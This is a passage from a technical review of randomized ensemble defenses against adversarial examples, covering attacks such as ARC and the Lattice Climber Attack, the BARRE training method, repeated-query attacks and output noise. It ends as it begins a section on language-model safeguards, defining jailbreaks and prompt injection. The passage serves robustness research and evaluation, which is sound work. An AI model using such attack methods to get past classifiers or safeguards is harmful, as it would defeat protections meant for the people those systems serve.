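| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner at 0.8 | 35 | 53 |
| CIFAR-100, unaltered | 58 | 56 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD at 0.031 | 26 | 40 |

Both attacks ran for 100 steps, five times as many as in training, and averaged over the two networks using the exact probabilities. But the Carlini–Wagner test was more lenient than it appears, because the researchers discarded any perturbation that exceeded the limit and scored the original picture instead.

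The CIFAR-10 figures also contain a warning sign. Suppose an attacker ignores the second network and uses PGD on the first alone, which lowers an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 42%. Even if the second network gets every one of these pictures right, the mixture's accuracy is at most

$$0.8\times 42+0.2\times 100=53.6\%.$$

This is below the reported 55%. The averaging attack was weaker than an attack that ignores one of the two networks, unless the first network was more robust than the one in the comparison.

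Pinot and colleagues claimed that their theorem guaranteed that a mixture would be at least as good as its first network. But the theorem assumes that the attacker incurs a penalty for each perturbed input, and the experiments imposed no penalty.

### Why raising the average loss can fail

A mixture's error on an image depends only on which of its networks misclassify it. Small changes to the image usually don't change which ones do, so the error has no useful gradient, and attackers raise a smooth loss instead. This works well for a single network, because a high enough loss means a wrong answer. With several networks, a perturbation can raise every network's loss a little without making any network misclassify the image.

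Two linear classifiers in a plane are enough to show this. Each is equally likely to answer, the input is at the origin, and a classifier is right when its score is positive:

$$f_1(u,v)=0.8-0.5u-0.87v,\qquad f_2(u,v)=0.8-0.5u+0.87v.$$

The attacker can move the input by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to 1. Each boundary is 0.8 away, and the directions of the shortest paths to them are 120° apart. The cross-entropy loss for a score $f$ is $\ln(1+e^{-f})$.

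| Move | Score of $f_1$ | Score of $f_2$ | Average loss | Classifiers fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.37 | Neither |
| (1, 0), along the average gradient | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.55 | Neither |
| (0.5, 0.87), straight at the boundary of $f_1$ | −0.2 | 1.3 | 0.52 | $f_1$ |

The highest average loss within the budget is 0.55, at a point where both classifiers are right. An attack that finds this maximum therefore yields an error of zero, even though the attacker can succeed half the time, as the third row shows.

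In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that this is a general weakness. Against linear classifiers, every step of the averaging attack is the same as a PGD step against a single classifier whose weights blend the members' weights, and that classifier may not be in the mixture. In the example, the blended classifier's boundary is vertical, so the attack moves straight to the right, which isn't the shortest route to either member's boundary.

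They also showed that the attack never moves if two classifiers have exactly opposite weights and give the input equal scores, because their gradients cancel. A random starting point would normally prevent this, but it would not help in the example above, where the useless perturbation has the highest average loss.

Experiments with neural networks gave similar results. On a CIFAR-10 mixture made by boosted adversarial training, accuracy was 61.1% under the averaging attack, 62.8% when the attack used a random start, and 62.95% when it used ten random starts and kept the perturbation with the highest average loss. The extra search found higher losses but did not fool the networks more often.

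### ARC, which attacks one network at a time

Dbouk and Shanbhag named their own attack ARC, for "attacking randomized ensembles of classifiers". It aims at one network at a time and judges each change by the mixture's error instead of its loss. For linear classifiers with two classes, one pass through the members is enough:

1. Start with no perturbation, and order the classifiers from the most to the least likely to answer.
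2. For the next classifier, compute the distance $\zeta$ to its boundary and the direction $g$ of the shortest route there.
3. Turn the current perturbation $\delta$ towards $g$ and rescale the result to the full budget $\varepsilon$:

$$\hat\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{\delta+\beta g}{\|\delta+\beta g\|}.$$

4. Keep $\hat\delta$ unless it raises the mixture's expected accuracy. Otherwise go back to $\delta$.
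5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining classifier.

The number $\beta$ sets how sharply the perturbation turns. If the boundary is within the budget, ARC uses

$$\beta=\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon-\zeta}\left|\frac{y\,w^{\top}\delta}{\|w\|_q}+\zeta\right|+\rho,$$

where $w$ holds the classifier's weights, $y$ is the correct class written as 1 or −1, $\|w\|_q$ is the matching measure of the weights' size, and $\rho$ is a small safety margin. This makes $\beta$ large enough for $\hat\delta$ to fool the current classifier, even if the earlier perturbation pointed the wrong way.

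In the example, ARC first moves the input to (0.5, 0.87), which fools $f_1$ and raises the error to 1/2. For $f_2$ the formula gives $\beta\approx6.55$ and a candidate at (0.62, −0.79). The candidate fools $f_2$, but $f_1$ classifies it correctly, so the error is still 1/2 and ARC reports the correct value.

For neural networks, ARC approximates each boundary as flat. At the current point, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class by dividing the gap between the two classes' scores by the size of that gap's gradient. It takes a limited step toward the nearest boundary, moves the result back inside the budget, and repeats the whole pass, 20 times for CIFAR-10. The search is slow with 100 classes, but considering only four boundaries made it more than 14 times faster without loss of accuracy.

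Dbouk and Shanbhag call an attack consistent if it finds a harmful perturbation whenever every member of the ensemble classifies the original input correctly and some perturbation within the budget fools at least one member. They proved that, for linear classifiers with two classes, ARC is consistent and the averaging attack is not. ARC is consistent because, if any permitted perturbation fools a classifier, that classifier's decision boundary lies within the budget, so ARC's candidate perturbation for that classifier will fool it.

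The theorem guarantees only that the attack does some harm, which may be less than the most it could do. An attack on ten classifiers is still consistent if it fools one when it could have fooled nine. The theorem also doesn't extend to neural networks, so the evidence for using ARC against them is experimental.

For those experiments, Dbouk and Shanbhag trained new mixtures with the method of Pinot and colleagues. They chose the selection probabilities that did best under the averaging attack, which meant selecting the first network about 90% of the time. They then ran both attacks on the same mixtures. The table shows accuracy in percent at 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

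| Dataset and network | First network alone, PGD | First network alone, ARC | Mixture, averaging attack | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7 | 42.4 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3 | 18.4 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.6 | 49.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3 | 21.0 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the apparent gain of 15 points became a loss of 5. The result was the same for four other architectures, whose mixtures scored 58% to 64% under the averaging attack and 43% to 49% under ARC. Some of the loss comes from comparing different attacks, since ARC is slightly stronger than PGD even against a single network. When both are attacked with ARC, the ResNet-20 mixture scores only 1.7 points lower than its first member.

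Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), who developed the MRBoost training method in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, broke the same defense independently. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, they averaged the networks' predicted probabilities instead of their losses. The cross-entropy loss can keep growing after a network is fooled, but a probability can't rise above 1, so this attack gains little by pushing further on that network.

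### A second network with no robustness of its own

The second network had learned to resist perturbations made against the first but had not been trained to resist those made against itself. PGD aimed directly at it reduced its accuracy to 0.0% at these budgets on all four datasets.

The two-network theorem shows why such a partner is nearly useless. On CIFAR-10, the second network's adversarial risk is 1 and the first network's is 0.576 under ARC. Random selection lowers the risk only if $s$, the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool each network separately but not both with the same perturbation, exceeds the difference between these risks, 0.424.

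The measured accuracies give an estimate of $s$. When the attacker can always fool the second network and the first has 90% of the draws, the mixture's accuracy under attack is

$$0.9\,(1-\eta_1)+0.1\,s .$$

Setting this to 0.407, with $1-\eta_1=0.424$, gives an $s$ of about 0.26. Adding the second network meant the attacker had to guess on some inputs, but too few to make up for that network's weakness. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the selection probabilities, accuracy under ARC was highest when the first network answered every time.

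The theory also shows that the original claims could not have been right. If one network in a pair has a risk of 1, random selection cannot bring the pair's risk below 0.5 unless the other network's risk is already below 0.5. A CIFAR-10 mixture of this kind therefore cannot exceed 50% accuracy under the worst attack, but the published figure was 55% and the later test gave 61.1%.

The same limit shows that ARC missed some harmful perturbations on SVHN. The first network is 49.0% accurate under ARC and the second has no robustness, so their mixture's robust accuracy can't exceed 50%, but the mixture was still 52.0% accurate under ARC.

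Training for diversity produces a similar weakness in every member. Dbouk and Shanbhag built a randomized ensemble from three ResNet-20s trained with DVERGE, which trains each network on examples made against the others. Each network classified about 87% of pictures correctly when the perturbations were made against another member, and almost none when they were made against itself.

Random selection could in theory have helped a lot here, since three networks that each have a risk of 1 have a joint risk of only 1/3 if no perturbation fools more than one of them. At 8/255, choosing among the three with equal probability gave 43.4% accuracy under the averaging attack, about the same as one adversarially trained network. Under ARC, accuracy was 14.9%, so one perturbation fooled 2.55 of the three networks on average.

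### The Lattice Climber Attack

ARC's narrow focus also causes errors. For example, two linear classifiers like those above could have boundaries 0.85 from the input, with the shortest routes to them only 60° apart. A move halfway between the two routes advances 0.87 towards each boundary, just enough to fool both classifiers. The averaging attack finds this move because the average gradient points in exactly that direction. ARC first heads straight for one boundary and then turns most of the way towards the other, and each of its candidates fools only one classifier.

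| Shortest routes to the boundaries | Highest possible error | Averaging attack | ARC | Lattice Climber Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 long, 120° apart | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.85 long, 60° apart | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

*Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (Gnecco Heredia, 2023) presented an attack meant to handle both cases, and *Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, 2025) gave a longer account. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues compared the older attacks on pairs of linear classifiers, varying the angle between the directions in which the two classifiers were vulnerable. Averaging did better when these directions were similar, and ARC did better when they diverged.

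The analysis starts from each network's vulnerability region, the set of points within the perturbation budget that the network misclassifies. Where several regions overlap, one perturbation fools all of those networks, so the best attack targets the overlap whose networks have the highest total probability of being selected.

They illustrate this with four networks. Some point in the budget fools networks 1, 2 and 3 together, another fools 1 and 4, and another fools 3 and 4, but no network can join any of these groups. With an even draw, three levels of guarantee lead to different results:

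- An effective attack always raises the error when that is possible. It may stop after fooling one network, for an error of 1/4.
- A maximal attack ends with a group that no further network can join. Its error is 3/4 if it ends with networks 1, 2 and 3, and 1/2 if it ends with either pair.
- An optimal attack always reaches 3/4.

Effectiveness is close to what Dbouk and Shanbhag called consistency. ARC is effective for linear classifiers with two classes, but it isn't maximal. The averaging attack is neither effective nor maximal. The new attack is named after the diagram of possible groups of networks, which mathematicians call a lattice. The attack climbs the lattice by adding one network at a time.

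It keeps a pool of networks that the current perturbation fools. For each remaining network, usually starting with the most likely to answer, it does the following:

1. Add the network to the pool.
2. Starting from the current perturbation, use PGD to reduce the average over the pool of $\max(y f_i(x),0)$, where $y$ is 1 or −1 and $y f_i(x)$ is positive when network $i$ is right.
3. If the average reaches zero, one perturbation fools the whole pool, so keep it and the new network.
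4. Otherwise remove the new network and return to the previous perturbation.

The quantity in step 2 is the reverse hinge loss. It is zero for every network that already misclassifies the input, so the attack uses the rest of its budget on the networks that still classify it correctly. In *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, Perdomo and Singer proposed the same loss for attacks on mixtures, a year before boosted adversarial training appeared.

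For linear classifiers with two classes, the average in step 2 is a convex function, so PGD with suitable settings reaches zero whenever a common perturbation exists. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues used this to prove that the attack is maximal. With two classifiers, the attack is even optimal if it starts with the more likely one.

Neural networks offer no such guarantee, so the attack instead tries, for each network, to raise the score of the highest-scoring wrong class above that of the correct one. It keeps any perturbation that increases the mixture's error, then resets the pool to the networks that the perturbation fools.

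### Why an optimal attack is hard to compute

A perturbation fools a linear classifier if it satisfies one linear inequality, so an attacker facing several such classifiers looks for a perturbation that satisfies as many of their inequalities as possible. Perdomo and Singer showed that this problem is NP-hard, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues later proved that it remains NP-hard even when every classifier is equally likely to be selected.

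The problem is difficult because the number of groups doubles with each added classifier, but this matters little for small mixtures. Five linear classifiers with two classes have only 32 possible groups, and a convex program can check whether a common perturbation exists for each group. Perdomo and Singer showed that an optimal attack takes polynomial time if the number of linear classifiers stays fixed.

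Real ensembles usually have between two and eight networks, so the theorem gives them little protection. An attacker also doesn't need the best perturbation for every picture, only one that works often enough. The theorem is more of a problem for evaluators, who can't be sure they have found the true adversarial risk of a large mixture. With a small ensemble, the attacker's harder problem is that a neural network's vulnerability region can have any shape, so PGD may miss a perturbation even when it attacks a single network.

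### How the three attacks compare on trained networks

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues tested the three attacks on ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255. They gave the older attacks more computation. For five networks, their own attack used at most 750 gradient computations per image, ARC up to 4,000, and the averaging attack up to 2,500 for each of several random starts. The table shows the percentage accuracy when each network is equally likely to be chosen. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

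| Ensemble | Averaging attack | ARC | Lattice Climber Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, trained with ADP | 0.4 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| Three, trained with GAL | 14.5 | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| Eight, trained with GAL | 3.9 | 11.7 | 15.9 |
| Three, trained with DVERGE | 39.2 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Five, adversarially trained | 47.2 | 49.2 | 42.7 |
| Five, trained with DVERGE and adversarial training | 42.2 | 44.6 | 39.9 |
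| Five, trained with MRBoost | 46.3 | 46.7 | 41.5 |

The new attack was the strongest against every ensemble of adversarially trained networks. It lowered the DVERGE ensemble's accuracy to 1.9%, so almost every picture had one perturbation that fooled all three networks. The averaging attack was still stronger against ADP, whose training does nothing to separate the networks' gradients, and against the eight GAL networks. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues suggest that GAL's networks differ close to the original picture but share weaknesses elsewhere within the perturbation budget, where a long averaging attack can find them.

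No attack is strongest in every case, so a sound evaluation would run all three and count the most harmful perturbation found for each picture. This could give lower figures than any single column, since different attacks may succeed on different pictures.

### Training a mixture against attacks on the whole mixture

Dbouk and Shanbhag followed their attack with a defense. In 2023 they proposed BARRE, a boosting algorithm for robust randomized ensembles. Like the method of Pinot and colleagues, it trains networks one after another, but each new network also has to withstand attacks on itself:

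1. Train the first network with ordinary adversarial training.
2. Make the next network a copy of the latest one and add it to the mixture.
3. For each batch of training pictures, attack the whole mixture, including the new network.
4. Update only the new network, so that it does better on these perturbed pictures.
5. Every ten passes through the data, recalculate the selection probabilities.
6. After 100 passes, go back to step 2, until the mixture is large enough.

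By the two-network theorem, a good second network should have low risk itself and also increase $s$. The second network in boosted adversarial training only increased $s$. Copying a robust network and including the copy in the attack keeps the new network's risk low. Training it on perturbations that fool the mixture makes it differ from the earlier networks on those perturbations.

Step 3 uses an averaging attack, even though ARC is stronger. When Dbouk and Shanbhag trained with ARC, the mixture became very robust on the training images but much less robust on new ones. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also concluded that training with stronger attacks doesn't produce more robust mixtures.

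Dbouk and Shanbhag compared BARRE with a single adversarially trained network, networks trained independently from different random starts, and networks from MRBoost. Each ensemble has five networks, or four for ResNet-18. The table shows accuracy in percent at 8/255 under a version of ARC that attacks the networks in random order. The random order lowered the accuracy of ensembles whose networks are drawn with equal probability by about one more point.

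| Networks | One network | Draw from independently trained networks | Draw from MRBoost networks | Draw from BARRE networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 42.0 | 45.8 | 46.7 | 47.4 |
| MobileNetV1, CIFAR-10 | 46.2 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 49.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 48.7 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 52.1 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 17.7 | 19.7 | 21.0 | 21.1 |

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, BARRE gained 5.4 points over a single network. Independent training alone accounts for 3.8 of those points, and BARRE's special procedure added the other 1.6. The procedure added less than a point with the two larger architectures.

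BARRE's five ResNet-20s are individually less robust than independently trained networks. Their accuracy under attack falls from 42.0% for the first to 37.0% for the last and averages 39.8%, compared with 42.1% for the independent networks. BARRE's improvement came from a larger expected matching penny gap, which measures the benefit of hiding which network is drawn. The gap is 7.5 points for BARRE, twice the 3.7 points for the independent networks, but the weaker members offset more than half of that increase.

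BARRE also takes more computation to train. An attack on a mixture requires a gradient from every member, so building a mixture of five networks takes about fifteen times as many attack gradients as training one network, and three times as many as training five separately.

### Equal computing cost

A defender could use the computation that a deterministic ensemble needs to run one larger network instead, or one drawn at random from several larger networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag's results allow this comparison at two levels of computation. The figures are percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the ARC attack, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

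| Operations per picture | Deterministic MRBoost ensemble of four small networks | One larger network | Random draw from four larger BARRE networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.3 billion | 46.3 (ResNet-20) | 46.2 (MobileNetV1) | 49.4 (MobileNetV1) |
| 1.1 to 1.2 billion | 49.4 (MobileNetV1) | 48.7 (ResNet-18) | 52.1 (ResNet-18) |

With equal compute, the deterministic ensemble outperforms a single larger network by less than a point, if at all, although Zhang and colleagues had concluded from their own experiments that MRBoost outperforms larger models trained end to end. The random draw is about three points better than either. It is also more accurate than the single network on unaltered pictures, by 0.5 points (79.5% compared with 79.0%) at the lower compute level and by 2.6 points at the higher one.

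Ensembles of up to four small networks are almost equally robust whether they combine the outputs of all their networks or run just one chosen at random. Four ResNet-20s trained with MRBoost scored 46.3% when all of them ran, and four trained with BARRE scored 46.4% when only one ran. Running one network saves arithmetic but not memory, and a device that can store four MobileNetV1s might be able to hold a single network that is better than any of them. All of these networks are small by current standards and score far below the best single model on RobustBench.

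### How much of the gain survives the newer attack

At a budget of 0.03, BARRE's mixture of five ResNet-20s had an accuracy of 46.1% under the Lattice Climber Attack, compared with 49.9% under ARC and 50.6% under the averaging attack. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 47.4% measured by Dbouk and Shanbhag, who used a slightly larger budget of 8/255.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues concluded that mixtures often do no better than a single network. For example, they noted that BARRE's five-network mixture is about as robust as the single ResNet-20 in the ARC paper. That network scored 45.7% under PGD at 8/255, but ARC reduced it to 42.4%. They were therefore comparing a mixture under a strong attack with a single network under a weaker one. They did not test a single network under the new attack.

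If the new attack also removes 3.8 points at 8/255, BARRE's 47.4% falls to about 43.6%, which is 1.6 points above the single network's 42.0% under ARC. The margin would be wider if the new attack also lowered the single network's score. BARRE's remaining advantage is probably roughly one to five points, and it uses five times the memory.

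## Fresh randomness and attackers who can try again

BARRE's advantage of one to five points over a single network applies to an attacker who submits each image once. Adversarial risk is an average over a single draw, so it doesn't cover an attacker who resubmits the image and gets a new draw each time.

### One submission or many

Suppose a perturbed image has a probability $p$ of getting a wrong answer each time the attacker submits it, and every draw is independent. The system answers correctly $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one wrong answer is

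$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

If $p$ is 0.3, one submission succeeds 30% of the time. The chance of at least one success is 51% after two submissions, 83% after five and $1-0.7^{10}$, or about 97%, after ten. A spammer who needs only one copy of a message to get through cares about the chance over ten submissions, while someone who alters a road sign to mislead passing cars cares more about the chance on a single try.

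The formula applies to one image at a time. If an attack succeeds 30% of the time because it always works on 30% of images and never on the rest, repeating it does not raise the success rate.

The formula also fails if the draws are correlated. In the extreme case, where the system keeps reusing its first draw, ten identical submissions are no more likely to succeed than one.

A block after a failure cuts the attempts short. Suppose the system catches each failed attempt with probability $d$ and then shuts the attacker out for good. The attacker eventually succeeds with probability

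$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}.$$

An attacker whose attempts each succeed with probability $p=0.3$ has an 81% chance of succeeding before being blocked if the system catches one failure in ten, 46% if it catches half of them, and 30% if it catches them all. An attacker who can open new accounts gets around the block.

If the attacker can't see the results, the formula still gives the chance that some submission worked, but the attacker doesn't know which one worked or when to stop. That hardly matters to the spammer, but it prevents someone from testing a file and using it only after it has passed.

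Repeated attempts can reverse the benefit of a randomized ensemble. In the earlier example of two networks with risks of 0.50 and 0.54, choosing between them with equal probability gave a risk of 0.47. The attacker always succeeded on 35% of inputs and had a 50% chance on another 24%. With two submissions, the risk is $0.35+0.24\times0.75=0.53$, which is higher than the better network's 0.50. With many submissions, it approaches 0.59, the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool at least one of the networks.

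An attacker with unlimited attempts does at least as well against a randomized ensemble as against its weakest member. In the CIFAR-10 mixture made by boosted adversarial training, the second network answered about 10% of queries and had no robustness. An attacker who targets that network and submits the same image 44 times has a 99% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, however robust the first network is.

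### The Nag Factor

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues named this weakness the Nag Factor in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. The name comes from research on children who keep asking their parents for something until they get it. The attacker in their threat model sends the same input repeatedly, sees only the predicted label and needs one wrong answer. Each query takes few resources and carries little risk.

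A random defense and a version with its random choices fixed in advance are equally likely to answer the first query correctly, provided nobody has tuned the input to the fixed choices. If an attacker submits the same input again, the fixed version repeats its answer. The random version makes new choices for each query, so it has to be right every time to withstand the attack.

Their first experiment used randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. The random version became less accurate than the fixed one as the number of attempts grew, even when each vote used 100 copies, as in the original defense. The test pictures had no adversarial perturbation, so the noise alone caused these errors. Larger votes only slow the decline. If a vote is wrong 2% of the time, 100 submissions have an 87%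 chance of producing at least one wrong answer.

In the PGD tests mentioned earlier, Lucas and colleagues found the two versions of smoothing equally robust once each vote used about five copies. DiffPure lost more when its noise was fixed. It scored 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised the score to 83%, and using three matched the fresh-noise score.

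The 21 points that DiffPure's fixed version lost are weak evidence that randomness helps. Adding a second pattern restored 16 of them, even though an attacker could easily average over two. The attack was also too weak to measure true robustness, since Du and colleagues later did far more damage to a defense of this type by using exact gradients.

Fixed defenses are also easier to check. Lucas and colleagues limited the search for perturbations to between one and six directions, tested a grid of points within that space, and compared the results with PGD's. They used k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defense that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and that other researchers had already broken. Of the pictures for which at least one search found a successful perturbation, the grid succeeded on 95% and one run of PGD on 63%. On an undefended network, one run of PGD succeeded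 on 92%. PGD's lower success rate against the defense suggests that k-Winners-Take-All makes perturbations harder for gradient attacks to find without removing them.

They recommend avoiding randomness whenever possible and testing a fixed version of any defense that uses it. Fixing the noise is a problem for randomized smoothing, because its certificate no longer holds if the attacker knows the noise in advance.

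### A game with one scored attempt per image

Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, let the attacker practice on the classifier with unlimited queries but submit only one candidate for each starting image, so trying again after a failed submission doesn't count. The attacker's score is the share of submitted candidates that the classifier gets wrong, with new randomness for each.

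They limited the entries because small changes to a successful perturbation usually produce more successful ones, which would inflate the score. With a random classifier, the limit also stops the attacker from retrying after a failure. An attacker whose perturbations each have a 30% chance of working scores about 30% in this game, but would succeed on 97% of the images with ten attempts at each. Practice can help the attacker find a better perturbation, but lucky successes during practice don't count toward the score.

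Sharad and colleagues tested a defense that adds random noise to every pixel and then smooths the picture or reduces its colour depth. The noise helped against attackers who knew the network but not the defense. Attacks designed for the defense, including expectation over transformation, defeated it and two other random defenses, though these attacks needed more steps or larger changes to the picture as randomness increased. The researchers suggested that random classifiers might still be safe where attackers must work in real time or make only very small changes.

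### How often to draw

A defender can limit retries by drawing a new network less often. The defender could compute the choice of network from a secret key and the submitted image, so that the same image always goes to the same network. The defender could also assign each user a network, or use one network for everyone and change it periodically.

The table applies these options to the two networks with risks of 0.50 and 0.54. The attacker knows both networks and sees the answers.

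| When the system draws | Risk after one submission | Risk after ten | How the attacker gets a new draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (always the better network) | 0.50 | 0.50 | Not possible |
| At every query | 0.47 | 0.59 | Resubmit the image |
| Once per image, with a secret key | 0.47 | 0.47 for identical images, 0.59 for altered ones | Change one pixel slightly |
| Once per user | 0.47 | 0.52 | Open another account |
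| Once per period, for everyone | 0.47 | 0.52 | Wait for the next change |

If the random choice of network is fixed for each image, an attacker can't get a new draw by resubmitting the same image, but can by altering it slightly. Fixing the choice for each user prevents both, but lets the attacker find out which network is answering. If a perturbation made for one network fails, the attacker tries one made for the other. The attack still fails on images where only the unused network is vulnerable, so the risk is the average of the two networks' risks. This is higher than the risk of always using the better network.

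Another reason to assign users different networks is that they may be able to study their own copies. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) proposes this so that a perturbation made on one copy is less likely to work on others. The paper also describes an obvious counterattack, in which the attacker trains a substitute on the target's answers and attacks the substitute.

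Replacing a network is most useful after someone has stolen it. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) looks for replacements that resist perturbations made on the stolen version, and assumes the owner can detect the theft. Replacing a network on a fixed schedule gives attackers a known window to work in, as Rashid and Such found with Morphence.

A secret can also protect a single network. Gmail uses a network called Magika to identify the type of each attachment and send it to the right malware scanner. Magika's parameters were public, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reports that changing 13 bytes of a malicious file fooled it in 90% of cases. The researchers then tested defenses that rely on a small secret, and Google deployed one of them. Against the new version, even a well-resourced attacker has to change 50 bytes to succeed 20%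 of the time. The secret doesn't stop attackers from querying the system or transferring perturbations from another model.

### Noise against attackers who learn from the answers

Fixed draws give consistent answers, and these help an attacker who doesn't know the networks and has to learn from queries. Such an attacker usually works with the margin $F(x)$, the score of the correct class minus the highest wrong score. A common way to estimate its gradient is to move the image a small distance $\mu$ in a random direction $u$ and compare the two answers:

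$$\hat g=\frac{F(x+\mu u)-F(x)}{\mu}\,u .$$

Like Square Attack, this method relies on small differences between answers, which fresh noise can hide.

Suppose a change lowers the margin by 0.01 and the defense adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each reported margin. To reduce the standard deviation of the measured difference to 0.005, half the true difference, the attacker has to average 800 queries at each point. A comparison that took two queries now takes 1,600. Attackers can work with less certainty at each step, but the noise still slows them down.

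*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2019) added noise to a network's output probabilities. In a test on 100 ImageNet pictures, an attack that always succeeded without noise succeeded 73% of the time when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, 2% at 0.1, and 1% at 0.24, the largest value tested.

They also tried averaging up to 100 answers and doubling the number of steps in another query-based attack, but its success rate did not improve. They attributed this mostly to the logarithm in the attacker's loss, because averaging the logarithms of noisy probabilities gives a different result from taking the logarithm of their average. An attacker can avoid that error by averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm. A white-box attacker defeated the defense by averaging a few samples.

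Adding noise to the input works in a similar way. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) reported that a small amount neutralized most of the eight query-based attacks it tested, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found that the effect depends on the ratio of the defender's noise $\nu$ to the attacker's step $\mu$. In their analysis, the number of queries that suffices for a gradient-estimating attack grows in proportion to

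$$\left(\frac{\nu}{\mu}+\frac{\sqrt2}{2}\right)^2 .$$

This is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that an attacker needs that many. The attacker can also take larger steps. When both $\nu$ and $\mu$ were 0.01, one such attack, NES, almost always succeeded on CIFAR-10. But larger steps make the gradient estimate less accurate. On ImageNet, raising $\mu$ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the attack's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

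Qin and colleagues then tuned the step size and the amount of averaging for each attack. The table shows results, in percent, for Square Attack with up to 10,000 queries and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05.

| Defense | CIFAR-10, accuracy without an attack | CIFAR-10, attack success | ImageNet, accuracy without an attack | ImageNet, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6 | 98.0 | 74.9 | 100.0 |
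| Input noise | 93.6 | 88.4 | 73.0 | 89.9 |
| Adversarial training | 89.5 | 50.1 | 61.6 | 84.1 |
| Both | 87.4 | 27.0 | 58.2 | 61.4 |

Noise alone did little against this attack, but adding it to an adversarially trained network lowered the attack's success rate by about 23 percentage points. Those networks tolerate noise better, so the researchers could use more of it.

### Averaging, labels and transfer

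Attackers have long repeated their queries to filter out a defender's randomness. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), an attacker sent each probe several times and discarded any that got inconsistent answers, which made the attack 16.7% more effective.

When queries are limited, averaging can help or hurt an attack. Qin and colleagues found that, with a total of 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers per step raised Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 69.9% to 87.9%. On ImageNet, the same averaging lowered NES's success rate from 23.8% to 21.9% because it left too few steps.

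The results for random scaling, which multiplies all of a network's scores by a random factor, also depend on how the attacker uses the queries. With factors between 0.5 and 1,000, *Random Logit Scaling* reports that attacks succeeded 44.5% of the time within 1,000 queries and 46.2% within 10,000. The paper takes this small increase as a sign that the defense provides real robustness and doesn't just delay attacks. But when Square Attack averaged 100 answers at each step, it succeeded 73% of the time, and its successful attacks took about 2,000 queries on average.

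An attacker who sees the scaled scores could in principle avoid averaging by using the ratio between score gaps, which scaling doesn't change. If three classes score 6, 4 and 1, the first class leads the others by 2 and 5, a ratio of 0.4. Multiplying every score by 10 changes the gaps to 20 and 50 but leaves the ratio at 0.4. The attacker could lower this ratio until the second class overtakes the first.

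Deterministic defenses can also mislead these attackers, but their effects are predictable and so easier to reverse. A defense called AAA alters the scores so that steps that seem to help the attacker often do the opposite. An attack from the random scaling paper switches direction after ten unsuccessful steps. It raised the success rate against AAA from 45.8% to 81.4%, and successful attacks took about 2,900 queries on average.

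*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* tested both this attack and averaging on a vision transformer, with 1,000 queries per picture. The more effective of the two succeeded 40.5% of the time against AAA, 36.2% against random scaling and 30.1% against the paper's own deterministic defense. The 30.1% figure probably understates the risk, since ordinary Square Attack succeeded 33.8% of the time against that defense in the paper's main $\ell_\infty$ test. Averaging ten answers per step used up the 1,000 queries in about 100 steps, so an attacker with more queries might do better against random scaling.

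Random scaling never changes which class has the highest score, so it has little effect on attacks that use only the predicted label. These attacks typically need thousands of queries, while the best score-based attacks can succeed with dozens.

Adding noise to a network's answers also does not stop an attacker from preparing a perturbation on another network and transferring it. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that stopping these transfer attacks would require changes to how networks are trained and designed. Qin and colleagues did not test transfer attacks because such attacks usually assume access to the target's training data, which real attackers would find hard to get.

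## What carries over to language-model safeguards

A large language model writes text in reply to a prompt. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests and often add safeguards such as guard models, which are separate models that label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. There are two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user words a prompt so that the model gives help it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in text, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while working for another person.

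Several groups have used randomness against these attacks, often citing the earlier work on images. They randomize the characters of the prompt, the settings used to generate the answer, the markers around untrusted text, or the choice of model. Only a random choice of model closely resembles a randomized ensemble.

### Altered copies of the prompt

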